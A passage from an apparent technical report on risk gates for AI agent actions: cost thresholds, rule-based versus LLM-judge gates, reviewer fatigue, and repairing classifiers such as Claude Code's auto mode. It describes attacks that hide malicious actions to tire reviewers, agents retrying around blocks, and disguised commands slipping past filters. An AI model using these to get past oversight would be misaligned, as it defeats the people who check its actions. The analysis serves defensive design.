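In all three cases, escalating everything is worse than escalating about two-thirds of actions. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumptions. If reviewers tire and the gate can pick out riskier actions at all, more reviews will usually do harm beyond some point. The simulation doesn't show where that point lies for real people, and Turan proposes a study to find out.

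Real reviewers may fit Turan's model poorly. The model assumes a reviewer who starts out perfect and then declines, but Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on. If they are typical, most of the problem exists before fatigue sets in, and reducing the number of prompts would fix only a small part of it. Judging by Yan's 60% figure, clearer prompts might help more.

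Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. Against a gate that escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions as cover. With a gate that escalated 26%, the reviewer stayed alert until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions, and then the attack began to work. Axelsson repeats 1948 advice for a similar tactic, that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal operations, when the guards are used to false alarms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind researchers, who anticipate attacks that target AI agents in order to cause this kind of reviewer fatigue.

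Every calculation in this section depends on p, and a team that can't agree on which actions are risky can't agree on p either, however carefully it sets the costs. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. The three sets of labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87, so the base rate of risky actions was 64% for the first and 30% for the second. Easier actions would produce less disagreement, and human reviewers might differ from simulated ones.

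### A retry costs less than an interruption

Because an agent in auto mode tries another approach after a block, a false positive usually results in one retry, which the user may never notice. Escalating the same action to a person interrupts them and delays the agent until they answer.

With invented times of ten seconds per retry and two minutes per interruption, 155 retries take about 26 minutes and 155 interruptions take more than five hours. A false negative that takes an hour to repair is above the break-even point for retries and far below it for interruptions. A gate that blocks an action and lets the agent continue can therefore use a much lower threshold than one that asks a person.

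By this calculation alone, using only auto mode's first stage would often be better, but ten seconds understates the harm of a false positive when false positives are frequent. The first stage blocks 8.5% of safe actions, so an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 safe actions, and Claude Code would then call in a person anyway. Some safe actions also have no substitute, so if the user wants a branch deleted and the gate blocks the deletion, the task fails.

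Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which reports how software practitioners make permission decisions, says that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous attempts and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three versions of the same dangerous action has a 43% chance of getting at least one past it. The real chance is probably lower, because a classifier that catches the first version will tend to catch similar ones. Anthropic also instructs the agent not to work around a block, and a person gets involved after repeated blocks. Even so, an error rate measured on single actions can understate the risk from an agent that retries.

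### Irreversible harm and the single cost ratio

Using a single ratio such as 50 to 1 means counting every dangerous action as equally harmful. Elkan points out that costs can differ from case to case, and gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. If the bank refuses the payment, it gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate, because the customer is annoyed. If the bank approves the payment, it loses the full amount if the payment was fraudulent and earns 2% of it if it was legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%. For a $10,000 payment, the threshold falls to about 2%.

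A gate can do the same if it can estimate the damage an action might cause. Subramani and colleagues note that the costs of a tool call often depend on the tool and its arguments, and that averages lead to cruder decisions. Turan's table partly accounts for this by assigning a cost of 5 to wrongly allowing an action that needed approval and 50 to allowing one that should never run. Applied separately, those costs give thresholds of about 17% and 2%.

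Card payments have a known maximum loss, but many agent actions don't. Anthropic's scale for rating harm runs from 0, for something the user can fully undo in their own workspace, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Nobody knows how many interruptions it would be worth accepting to prevent a leak like that. The rare worst cases also dominate the average harm. Suppose a false negative is usually as bad as 50 unnecessary interruptions, but one in a hundred is as bad as 50,000. The average is then about 550, and the threshold for review falls from 2% to about 0.2%. To check a score's accuracy at that level, a team would need more than 5,000 labelled actions with that score to find about ten dangerous ones.

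Using expected cost also assumes that losses average out over many decisions. This is reasonable for overwritten scratch files, which an agent can recreate. The assumption can fail when a company loses the only copy of its customer database, because the company may go out of business before the benefit of avoiding thousands of interruptions makes up for the loss.

For harm of this kind, the formula in practice produces a fixed rule. If a false negative is a million times as bad as a false positive, the gate should stop any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. No score can reliably distinguish one in a million from one in ten thousand, so the gate has to stop every action of that type. A team can set thresholds for the remaining actions by weighing the harm from each kind of error, with a lower threshold for actions that are hard to undo.

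Reducing the harm from an error is sometimes easier than improving the gate. If the system backs up files before every deletion, a wrong deletion takes only a few minutes to undo, and the gate can allow many more deletions without review. Backups don't help with leaks, because no one can take back what a stranger has copied. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action, which would help people save their attention for the ones they can't reverse.

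Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even with auto mode on. Its testers did poorly, but a paid tester facing a fiftieth prompt is in a very different position from an engineer who checks three important changes a day on a system they know and would have to repair.

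## Which method makes fewer errors

In the most direct comparison so far, hand-written rules stopped fewer safe actions than an LLM judge but allowed more dangerous ones. Yang, an independent researcher working alone, published the results in May 2026, using rules from the open-source gate AgentTrust. Which method did better depends on how bad each kind of error is, and several features of the test favour the rules.

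### Rules and a judge on the same actions

AgentTrust has 170 rules. Each consists of a text pattern, the types of action it applies to, a risk level and a verdict. For example, one rule warns about commands that use administrator rights, and another blocks commands that download a script and immediately run it. A command that does both is blocked, because the gate applies the most severe verdict when several rules match. Adding a rule can therefore only make the gate stricter. By default, the gate allows anything that matches no pattern.

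AgentTrust rewrites disguised commands in plain form before matching. For example, someone can hide the delete command "rm" by storing it under another name and using that name instead.

Yang assembled two sets of test actions. The first has 300, spread evenly over six areas such as file operations and network access. Yang labelled 133 of them "allow", 38 "warn" and 129 "block". Some differ only in a detail. For example, deleting a folder of downloaded packages is safe, but the same command aimed at the whole disk is disastrous. The second set has 630 actions, with 188 labelled "allow", 98 "warn" and 344 "block". It includes more commands for cloud services, and about 95 of its actions are disguised.

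The LLM judge was DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, with a short prompt and no worked examples. Yang also tested a list of 50 simple patterns and a layered gate. The gate accepted every block from the rules, sent everything else to the judge, and used the more severe verdict.

| Gate | False positive rate, 300 actions | False negative rate, 300 actions | False positive rate, 630 actions | False negative rate, 630 actions |
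|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple patterns | 0% | 88.4% | 0% | 85.2% |
| 170 rules | 2.3% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| LLM judge | 7.5% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Rules plus judge | 9.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Yang claims that the rules beat the judge on every measure, but the judge had a lower false negative rate in both sets. In the first set, the judge allowed three of the 129 dangerous actions and the rules allowed seven. In the second, the judge allowed six of 344 and the rules allowed 22. The difference in the first set could easily be due to chance, but the difference in the second probably isn't.

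The rules produced fewer false positives, took about two milliseconds per action compared with more than a second for the judge, and were more accurate overall. On the first set, 95.0% of the rules' verdicts matched Yang's labels, compared with 82.3% of the judge's. Most of that gap comes from actions labelled "warn" and from dangerous actions that the judge escalated instead of blocking. These account for 40 of the judge's 53 wrong verdicts, and only the other 13 count as false positives or false negatives.

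Some of those 40 may still matter. Yang's false positive rate covers only the actions labelled "allow", so it leaves out actions that the judge stopped when it should have let them run with a warning. It also counts a warning about a safe action as a false positive, even though the action still runs. The rates in the table are therefore only a rough guide to how often each gate would interrupt an agent.

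The layered gate missed one dangerous action in each set. If the judge answered consistently, that action was the only one both the rules and the judge missed, so their mistakes were almost entirely different. A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses, so this is good evidence for layering.

Yang also tested NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit for controlling chatbots, using the same DeepSeek model to make the decisions. It flagged 96.2% of the safe actions in the first set, including routine ones such as checking the status of a project's code. Yang attributes this to the toolkit's design for chatbots, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm. The same model had a false positive rate of only 7.5% with a different set of instructions, so a team needs to test its own LLM judge rather than rely on a published error rate.

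### How costs and base rates change the ranking

On the first 300 actions, the judge made seven more false positives than the rules and four fewer false negatives. The judge's errors therefore do less total harm if a false negative is more than 1.75 times as bad as a false positive. Nearly everyone would agree that missing a deleted database or a leaked password is at least that much worse.

But 43% of the actions in this set are dangerous. At the 0.5% base rate assumed earlier, the judge would make about 517 more false positives than the rules per 10,000 actions and only about 1.55 fewer false negatives. The judge would then do less harm than the rules only if a false negative were at least 334 times as bad as a false positive.

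The break-even point is much lower on the second set, at about 47. Much of the difference comes from the judge's false positive rate, which was less than half its rate on the first set. The judge wrongly flagged six of the 188 safe actions and the rules wrongly flagged four, so a few different verdicts would change the break-even point a lot.

The next table extends the calculation to all four gates, again assuming a base rate of 0.5%. It shows which gate does the least total harm, depending on how many false positives are as harmful as one false negative.

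| Gate with the least total harm | Using rates from the 300 actions | Using rates from the 630 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simple patterns | Below about 5 | Below about 5 |
| 170 rules | About 5 to 290 | About 5 to 47 |
| LLM judge alone | Never | About 47 to 227 |
| Rules plus judge | Above about 290 | Above about 227 |

The rules alone perform well for routine work, where a mistake takes a few minutes to repair. When mistakes are very harmful, the layered gate has the best results in both columns, which agrees with Yang's advice to use it for production data and irreversible operations.

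Yang also tried running the judge less often, only on actions for which the rules return "warn" or "review". In a pilot on the 300 actions, this kept about 80% of the reduction in false negatives and added only about 30% as many false positives. Those figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 4.3% and a false negative rate of 1.7%, both lower than for the judge alone. They also suggest that the rules had flagged most of the dangerous actions they missed, but only with a warning.

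### Testing rules on the cases that shaped them

The 630 actions weren't a fair test of the rules. Yang wrote them after freezing a version of the rules, but when an action revealed a gap, Yang added a rule to fill it and kept the action in the test. The 6.4% false negative rate was measured after these repairs, so the rules would probably miss more on commands that Yang had never tried. The judge was not adjusted to the test actions in this way. Yang acknowledges that the results don't show how the rules perform on new cases.

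The 300 actions had guided the rules' development from the start. Accuracy on them rose from 44.3% with 22 rules to 94.0% with 68. Expanding the list from 86 rules to 170 made almost no difference, with accuracy going from 97.7% to 97.0%. Those last 84 rules may be very useful in practice, but results on this set can't show it. The later figures include four rules that recognise invented website names used in the test, such as "evil.com". Yang leaves those four rules out of the main results, which lowers accuracy to 95.0%.

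The results also depend heavily on which actions are in the test. Removing the step that rewrites disguised commands raises the rules' false negative rate from 6.4% to 15.7% on the second set, but doesn't change it on the first, because few commands in that set are disguised. The component that looks for dangerous sequences of actions made no difference on either set, because Yang tested each action by itself.

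Even careful authors can let a test influence their rules. For *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), Lee built an agent that answers business questions by querying a company's database. Before the final test, Lee found five phrases in the agent's hand-written word list that appeared in none of the development questions but would have led the agent to recognise all 16 ambiguous test questions as ambiguous. After Lee deleted the phrases, the agent handled four of the 16 correctly. Lee warns that deleting the phrases can't undo other decisions made with knowledge of the test.

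The labels in Yang's test may also favour the rules. Yang labelled the first set alone, using a written procedure to check whether anyone can undo the action, whether it reaches beyond the project and whether it involves credentials, and then to convert the answers into a verdict. This procedure is close to a hand-coded score, so a gate that Yang built on the same ideas will tend to agree with the labels. A judge that weighs the circumstances differently will be marked wrong even when its verdict is reasonable.

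For example, the judge flagged some routine commands, such as one that copied files to a staging server (a system for trying out changes before release). Yang counts these as false positives and explains that the judge lacked information about the project's policies. But if a company keeps real customer data on its staging server, flagging that command might be correct.

### A hand-weighted score that beat a fitted one

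Lee also compared hand-chosen weights with fitted ones on the same answers. Lee's agent writes a database query, runs it and applies fixed checks to the result. Depending on a confidence score, the agent then returns the answer, passes the question to a larger model or declines to answer. Returning a wrong answer is much less dangerous than deleting a database, but it can still put a wrong sales figure in a report.

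Lee's first confidence score combined the agent's own check results using hand-chosen weights. Most answers to the development questions got the same score, because every answer that reached scoring had passed the same checks. Lee therefore replaced this method with a logistic regression using four measurements: the number of tables the query joined, the query's length, the number of repair attempts, and the number of unresolved problems.

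In the final test, the agent returned 37 answers, of which 24 were right and 13 were wrong. Lee scored them with both methods.

| Measure (lower is better) | Hand-weighted score | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.164 | 0.436 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.189 | 0.337 |
| Brier score | 0.253 | 0.336 |

The first measure tests how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It ranks the answers from most to least confident and averages the error rates for the top one, the top two and so on through all 37. With 13 wrong answers, a perfect ranking would score about 0.075 and a random one would average about 0.351. The fitted model scored 0.436, which is worse than the random average.

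Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A method that always said 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25, and neither of Lee's methods did better. The hand-weighted score was useful for ranking answers, but its probabilities were of little use.

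Lee traces the fitted model's failure to its training examples, which came only from questions that the database could answer. Among those examples, long queries with many joins tended to be wrong, so the model learned to rate complicated queries as risky. In the test, all 13 errors were answers to questions that the agent should have declined or asked the user to clarify. The training examples included no errors of that kind, and an unanswerable question can easily lead to a short, simple query.

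A gate for agent actions could fail in the same way. If its training data contained only attacks, it might rate an honest mistake as safe because the command looked nothing like an attack. Fitting the model to every kind of question might have reversed Lee's result, so the result is better evidence about choosing training examples than about fitted weights in general. It is also based on 37 answers, from a test built on only ten question templates.

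In a separate trial during development, Lee compared a rule with a small language model's judgement. When a word such as "revenue" matched two definitions in the company's records, the rule made the agent ask the user which one they meant. Letting the model choose instead avoided a few unnecessary questions, but it produced four times as many confident answers to user questions that really were ambiguous. A larger model might choose better.

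### Two ways to rank software vulnerabilities

Computer security has a much longer record of comparing hand-designed scores with trained ones. Researchers and companies publish tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a year, and each gets a CVE number in a public catalogue. No organisation can fix them all at once, so security teams have to decide which to fix first. Deciding which actions a gate should send to a person is a similar problem.

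The hand-designed score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which belongs to the non-profit organisation FIRST. Someone rates a vulnerability on a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. A formula then turns the ratings into a severity score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the formula for a vulnerability that affects only the component containing it is:

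impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × R × D × L × U

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality (an attacker can read data), integrity (an attacker can change it) and availability (an attacker can make the system unusable). The impact formula combines them by noisy-OR, the method described earlier for combining separate causes of harm. R, D, L and U describe the attacker's route, the difficulty of the attack, the login rights it needs and whether a user has to do something. If there is no impact, the score is 0.

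A vulnerability scores 9.8 if anyone on the internet can easily exploit it, without logging in and without a user's help, to take complete control of a program. The formula sets C, I and A to 0.56, D to 0.77, and R, L and U to 0.85. This gives about 5.9 for impact and 3.9 for exploitability, which add up to 9.8.

Version 4 uses a lookup table instead of this formula. According to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, a vulnerability's ratings determine its level in each of six groups, and the combination of levels determines the score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* adds that the basic score reflects the worst case for current threats and the organisation's own circumstances until someone supplies that information.

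The trained score, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. SANS, a security training organisation, describes it as a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model uses about 1,400 signals, updated daily, such as whether anyone has published attack code.

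In Empirical Security's *EPSS*, the company that develops the model explains that its weights come from data on real attacks.

### Coverage, efficiency and effort

EPSS researchers compare the two scores on three measures. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that a team would repair by following the score, so it equals 100% minus the false negative rate. Efficiency is the share of repaired vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Effort is the share of all vulnerabilities that the team would repair.

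Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* gives the most recent figures for coverage and efficiency. It compares the common policy of fixing every vulnerability that has a CVSS score of 7 or more to an EPSS threshold that gives similar coverage.

| Policy | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | About 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS threshold with similar coverage | 6% | 47% | About 75% |

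These figures imply that attackers exploited about 4% of the vulnerabilities within the 30 days. Both policies miss about a quarter of those, but the implied false positive rate is about 50% for CVSS and 3% for EPSS.

Earlier versions of EPSS had a similar advantage. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), the same CVSS policy reached 82.1% coverage by repairing 58.1% of vulnerabilities, while EPSS reached that coverage by repairing 7.3%. The first version used just 16 variables so that people could run it in a spreadsheet. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), 181 repairs chosen with the trained model gave the same coverage as 813 repairs chosen by a CVSS score of 9 or more. A trained score can therefore do much better than CVSS and still be short enough to read.

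The current version of EPSS, released in June 2026, has no published coverage figures to compare. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports only a ranking score, which rose from 0.514 for version 4 to 0.633 for version 5 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

Empirical Security sells support for EPSS and judges the model by the same kind of attack data it uses for training. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested the model independently, using a different outcome. They took 38,368 vulnerabilities published between March and December 2025 and reconstructed the scores each one had 30 days after publication. They then selected the top 5% by each score and counted how many entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities within the next 180 days.

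Of the 40 vulnerabilities that entered the catalogue, the EPSS selection included 16 and the CVSS selection five. For vulnerabilities published in the first three months of 2026, the EPSS selection included three of 11 and the CVSS selection four. Both tests used version 4 of EPSS.

Much of the CVSS result depended on how Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties. In the 2025 data, 3,743 vulnerabilities scored exactly 9.8 but only 1,678 places remained, so the researchers chose the oldest. The best possible choice would have raised the CVSS total from five to nine, still well below 16. In the 2026 data, the CVSS total could have been anywhere from one to five depending on the choice, so those 11 cases don't show which score is better.

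A points table for agent actions would have the same problem. If a team can review 100 actions a day and 400 share the top score, the team can't use the points to choose which 100 to review.

More than half of the vulnerabilities that entered the catalogue were in neither selection. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) criticises EPSS more directly, reporting that only 8.3% of vulnerabilities in the catalogue had ever scored above 0.9 before they were listed, and that 22.4% had no score before then. The missing scores are a serious weakness for early warning. The 0.9 cut-off is a less convincing test, because few vulnerabilities are likely enough to be attacked to justify a 90% forecast. The 2023 evaluation reached 82% coverage with a threshold of only 0.088.

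### Why severity and likelihood are different targets

CVSS describes how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be. It wasn't designed to predict attacks, so comparing its scores with a record of attacks doesn't test them for their intended purpose. Attackers may never exploit a vulnerability that scores 9.8 and gives full control of an obscure program, yet exploit a milder one in a popular product within days.

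The formula itself can also be tested against expert opinion. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, studied how well the version 3 formula matched the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. A formula could match their opinions about severity perfectly and still predict attackers' behavior poorly.

CVSS and EPSS scores can change in opposite directions, as they did for one vulnerability in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%. After 30 days, a second organisation's rating had lowered the CVSS score to 8.8, which took it out of the top 5%, while the EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. The vulnerability entered the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities less than three months after publication.

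A likelihood also depends on the period it covers. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compares several scores on the same vulnerabilities and finds that extending the EPSS forecast from 30 days to a year produces much higher values. It also finds that two successive versions of CVSS often rate the same vulnerability's severity differently, so a hand-designed score isn't necessarily a stable standard.

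A gate needs both likelihood and severity. In the threshold formula from the previous section, likelihood is the probability p and severity is the loss from a false negative.

The invented points table near the start mixes severity with how likely the action is to be wanted. It adds 40 points for an irreversible action, which reflects severity, and subtracts 20 when the user named the target, which reflects likelihood. A designer could keep the points for severity and estimate the likelihood separately, for example with a trained model.

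EPSS's advantage is therefore good evidence for training a model on the outcome a team wants to predict. It is weaker evidence that fitted weights beat hand-chosen ones, because EPSS also uses far more information than CVSS and updates it every day. A fairer comparison would give an expert the same information and ask them to choose weights that predict attacks.

EPSS also has far more examples to learn from than most gates would, with evidence of attacks on about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month.

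### A test that would settle the matter

To find out which method makes fewer errors, someone would have to test both on real actions that neither development team had seen. The teams would get the same development data and the same amount of time, then freeze their systems. The test would use only actions recorded after the freeze, so nobody could add a rule or reword a prompt in response to them.

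The labels would have to come from people who built neither gate and can't see either gate's verdicts. They would also need to know what the user had asked for and, where possible, what happened afterwards. At least two people should label each action. Lee relabelled 50 test questions after a delay and gave 46 the same label, but acknowledges that this doesn't show whether someone else would agree. Ji and colleagues, who had no part in building auto mode, avoided some of these problems in AmPermBench, but they used invented tasks and didn't test a rule-based gate alongside auto mode.

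The two gates should also be compared at the same false positive rate, because Yang's judge may have missed fewer dangerous actions than the rules partly by being stricter. To check this, Yang could have asked the judge for a risk score instead of a verdict and raised the threshold until the judge stopped 2.3% of safe actions, as the rules did. If the judge still missed less than 5.4% of dangerous actions, the rules' rate, it would be better at telling safe actions from dangerous ones. Repeating the comparison at several false positive rates would show whether the result depends on how strict the gates are.

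Such a test would need about 500 dangerous actions to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Yang's first set. At a base rate of 0.5%, that means collecting about 100,000 actions.

Researchers could find out whether a risk score or a classifier makes fewer errors by labeling only the actions on which the two disagree. If both allow an action or both stop it, they are either both right or both wrong, so it can't affect the comparison. Since nearly all actions are safe, the researchers could approximately match the false positive rates by setting both methods to stop the same share of all actions. If each stopped 2% of 100,000 actions, they could disagree on at most 4,000. The method that stopped more of the dangerous actions among these disagreements would have both fewer false negatives and fewer false positives.

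A company with a log of its agents' actions could run this comparison with a few weeks of labelling. It would learn which gate misses fewer dangerous actions, but not how many get past both. To estimate that, it would also have to label a random sample of the actions that both gates allowed.

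## Tracing and repairing a wrong decision

When a gate lets a dangerous action through, someone has to find the cause and change the gate without making its other decisions worse. In the confidential script example from the invented points table, the gate allowed an agent to post the script on a public site to get help with debugging.

### Repairing the points table

Finding the cause takes a minute. The script got only 25 points, all for reaching outside the project, and the threshold is 50. The table has no feature for making something public.

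The next table compares three of several ways to raise the script's score above the threshold. It also includes an email to a customer the user hadn't named.

| Repair | Post the script | Look up documentation | Email a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25, allow | 25, allow | 25, allow |
| Lower the threshold to 25 | 25, stop | 25, stop | 25, stop |
| Count any file or message sent outside as irreversible | 65, stop | 25, allow | 65, stop |
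| Add 30 points for posting where anyone can read it | 55, stop | 25, allow | 25, allow |

The new feature causes the fewest new errors, so the team tests it on past actions. Suppose the log contains 10,000 actions, 60 of which posted something in public. In 45 of those, the user had named the exact place, so they score 35 and still go through. The other 15 now score 55 and are sent for review. One is the script. The team reads the other 14 and finds them all harmless, such as comments on a public bug tracker. The repair adds 14 false positives, which raises the false positive rate by about 0.14 percentage points.

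The other 9,940 scores stay the same because those actions don't have the new feature. The team knows in advance that extra points can only make the gate stricter, and can check the whole repair by reading 15 actions.

However, a program has to detect that a command posts something publicly, probably by checking a list of sites. If the agent uses a site that isn't on the list, the script scores 25 again.

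Tracing is also harder when no rule matched. Each report from AgentTrust, the open-source gate with 170 rules, lists the identifiers of the rules that matched an action, so an engineer can quickly find the rule that caused a false positive. The list may be empty after a false negative, and the engineer then has to work out what is missing.

Yang traced nine wrong verdicts by hand. Three involved software packages with names deceptively similar to those of real packages, which the gate can't recognise without an outside database of package names. Four were commands with several layers of disguise, and the gate had removed only the outermost layer. The last two depended on what data a command was sending, so Yang considers them cases for the LLM judge. Adding another text pattern would be a poor repair for any of the nine.

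### Repairing a trained classifier

The logistic regression from the first section gave the script and the documentation lookup the same 31% probability of danger. It needs the new feature too, and adding one usually means refitting all the weights.

Refitting can change decisions that have nothing to do with the script. The old model's weight for reaching outside the project included some danger that came from public posts. Suppose the new feature gets a weight of 2.0, the weight for reaching outside falls from 2.2 to 1.6, and the rest stay the same. The script then rises to 65%, and the lookup falls from 31% to 20%, below the 30% threshold. Both changes are improvements. But an email that sends one customer's invoice to another has the same features as the lookup, so it also falls to 20%, and the new gate allows a leak that the old one stopped.

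The team could avoid this by keeping the old weights and fitting only the new one. The change would then affect only public posts, as it did in the points table. Leaving the other weights alone keeps a repair contained, whether a person or an algorithm chose them.

A fine-tuned language model has no single weight to adjust. The team would have to collect or generate examples, both safe and dangerous, of agents posting files on various sites. Training on these examples changes parameters that the model also uses for other decisions.

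With an LLM judge, the team can instead add a sentence to the criteria, such as "Block posting project files on any site that outsiders can read, unless the user named that site." This is quick to write and covers sites nobody has listed. But the judge processes all its criteria for every action, so a new sentence about public posts could affect its verdict on a deletion.

The team can still run the old and new versions on the same log and read only the actions whose verdicts changed. The edit may change verdicts on any kind of action, in either direction. Some verdicts would have changed without the edit, because hosted language models can answer the same question differently even with their randomness setting at zero, as Yang notes. Running the old version twice shows roughly how many verdicts change by chance. The team should also test every new version on a collection of past incidents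 and attacks.

### How much one repair gained and lost

Anthropic has published figures for a repair of this kind. Over two weeks, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find attacks that auto mode would miss. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks with Anthropic and kept a separate set for a later test.

Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting. For example, before the agent sends code to a repository, the classifier now receives the result of a check on whether that repository is public, private or trusted. The points table lacked much the same fact. Either kind of gate can make the same mistake when a fact is missing, and supplying the fact can fix it.

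On the attacks Apollo had kept back, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the false negative rate fell from 12% to 7%.

A loss of 2% matters more than it may seem, because it applies to a much larger group. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the repair would catch 60 of them and lose about 18 of the other 880, for a net gain of 42. In general, if the old version missed a share m of attacks, this repair helps only when

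0.5 × m > 0.02 × (1 − m)

which is true when m is above about 4%. The same trade would have made a classifier with fewer misses worse.

Anthropic never had the second set of attacks, so the improvement on that set is good evidence that the repair works beyond the examples that prompted it. But Apollo produced both sets, and attacks from another source might give a different result. Anthropic also doesn't report how the repair affected safe actions. If the classifier simply became stricter, some of the gain came with more false positives. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in real use.

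### A fault in readable code

Readable code can also hide a serious fault. AgentTrust gives each action a verdict and a risk rating of none, low, medium, high or critical. In version 0.3 and earlier, the code unintentionally capped ratings at medium, even when a rule for a high or critical risk matched.

Yang later ran the old versions on the current set of 300 labelled actions. Version 0.3.0 gave the right verdict for 94.0% of them but the right risk rating for only 31.3%. Version 0.3.1 got 97.7% of the verdicts and 76.7% of the ratings right. Removing the limit probably explains most of the improvement, since the number of correct ratings rose by about 136, and 138 of the 300 actions are labelled high or critical. Version 0.3.1 also had 18 more rules, which may explain some of it.

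AgentTrust's source code is public, but a reader who checked its rules one by one would probably have missed the fault, which was in the code that processes them. The fault was also hard to spot from the verdicts, because each rule has its own verdict as well as a risk level. A team that checked only the verdicts might have been satisfied with 94%. If it had then escalated every action rated "high" or above, it would have missed many of the worst ones.

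A simple test that a command to erase the whole disk is rated critical could have revealed the problem. Readable code made the fault easy to repair once someone knew about it, because removing one limit corrected the ratings for many rules at once. A team that retrains a classifier to correct a similar bias can't be sure it has removed the bias everywhere.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

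If nobody can read a model, a team can build a simpler model that imitates it and use that as an explanation. Rudin argues against doing this for decisions with serious consequences and recommends using a readable model in the first place.

Her main objection is that this kind of explanation can't be completely accurate. If the simple model always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

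A simple model built to imitate another can also match its predictions while using different factors. The news organisation ProPublica built one to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest. Its model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. Rudin says that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. If so, an imitation could match many of COMPAS's predictions by using race directly.

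A team repairing a gate could make the same mistake. Suppose its classifier blocks files with "internal" in their names, and the agents post most of those files on one site. A simple model trained to imitate the classifier might use the site to predict its verdicts. The team would then rewrite its criteria for that site, and the classifier would keep allowing confidential files with other names.

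Rudin argues that black boxes and interpretable models often differ little in accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests. Many people accept black boxes because they expect them to be more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Readable results helped her team more, because they revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen.

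She also gives a theoretical reason to expect that a good readable model exists. Many different models can often fit a limited dataset with nearly the same accuracy. The larger and more varied this set of models, the more likely it is to include a simple one.

This argument is strongest when someone has already turned each case into a short list of meaningful features. A gate starts with a command and a conversation, and turning them into features may discard what matters. With the original five features, for example, even the best readable model couldn't tell the script from the documentation lookup. Rudin accepts that images need a different kind of readable model, and describes a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. A gate could perhaps similarly show which past incidents an action resembles.

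An imperfect explanation is also more useful to an engineer than to a defendant, who needs the true reason for the decision in their case. An engineer can treat the explanation as a guess, change the relevant part of the action and run the gate again. If the verdict stays the same, the engineer tries another guess. Rudin's warning still applies to teams that skip this check.

Anyone trying to avoid review can also read a risk score's published rules, though Rudin argues that a score people can game was probably badly designed.

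### Whole-number points learned from data

Rudin's alternative doesn't require people to choose the points themselves. Ustun and Rudin developed RiskSLIM, a method that learns a short points table from labelled cases. It searches for the table that minimises

average logistic loss + C × number of features used

The points must be whole numbers, for example from −5 to 5. The logistic loss is the same penalty that logistic regression uses, and C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to use one fewer feature. With 48 possible features and at most five in the table, there are more than 170 billion ways to assign the points. The algorithm therefore calculates how good the best table in a group could be and discards the group if that can't beat the best table found so far. If it finishes, it has proved that no other table within the same limits does better.

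One table learned this way predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Its five items cover past arrests and age, and each adds or subtracts one point. A total of 1 means a 50% risk. Each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a total of 2 means 73% and a total of 4 means 95%.

Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with common shortcuts on six datasets, using at most five features. The next table shows three of them. One shortcut gives every feature a weight of 1 or −1. The other scales the weights of a logistic regression so that the largest is 5, then rounds them. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a person who was rearrested, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give 0.5. A lower calibration error is better.

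| Task | Measure | Equal points | Scaled and rounded | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict rearrest | Ranking score | 0.698 | 0.692 | 0.699 |
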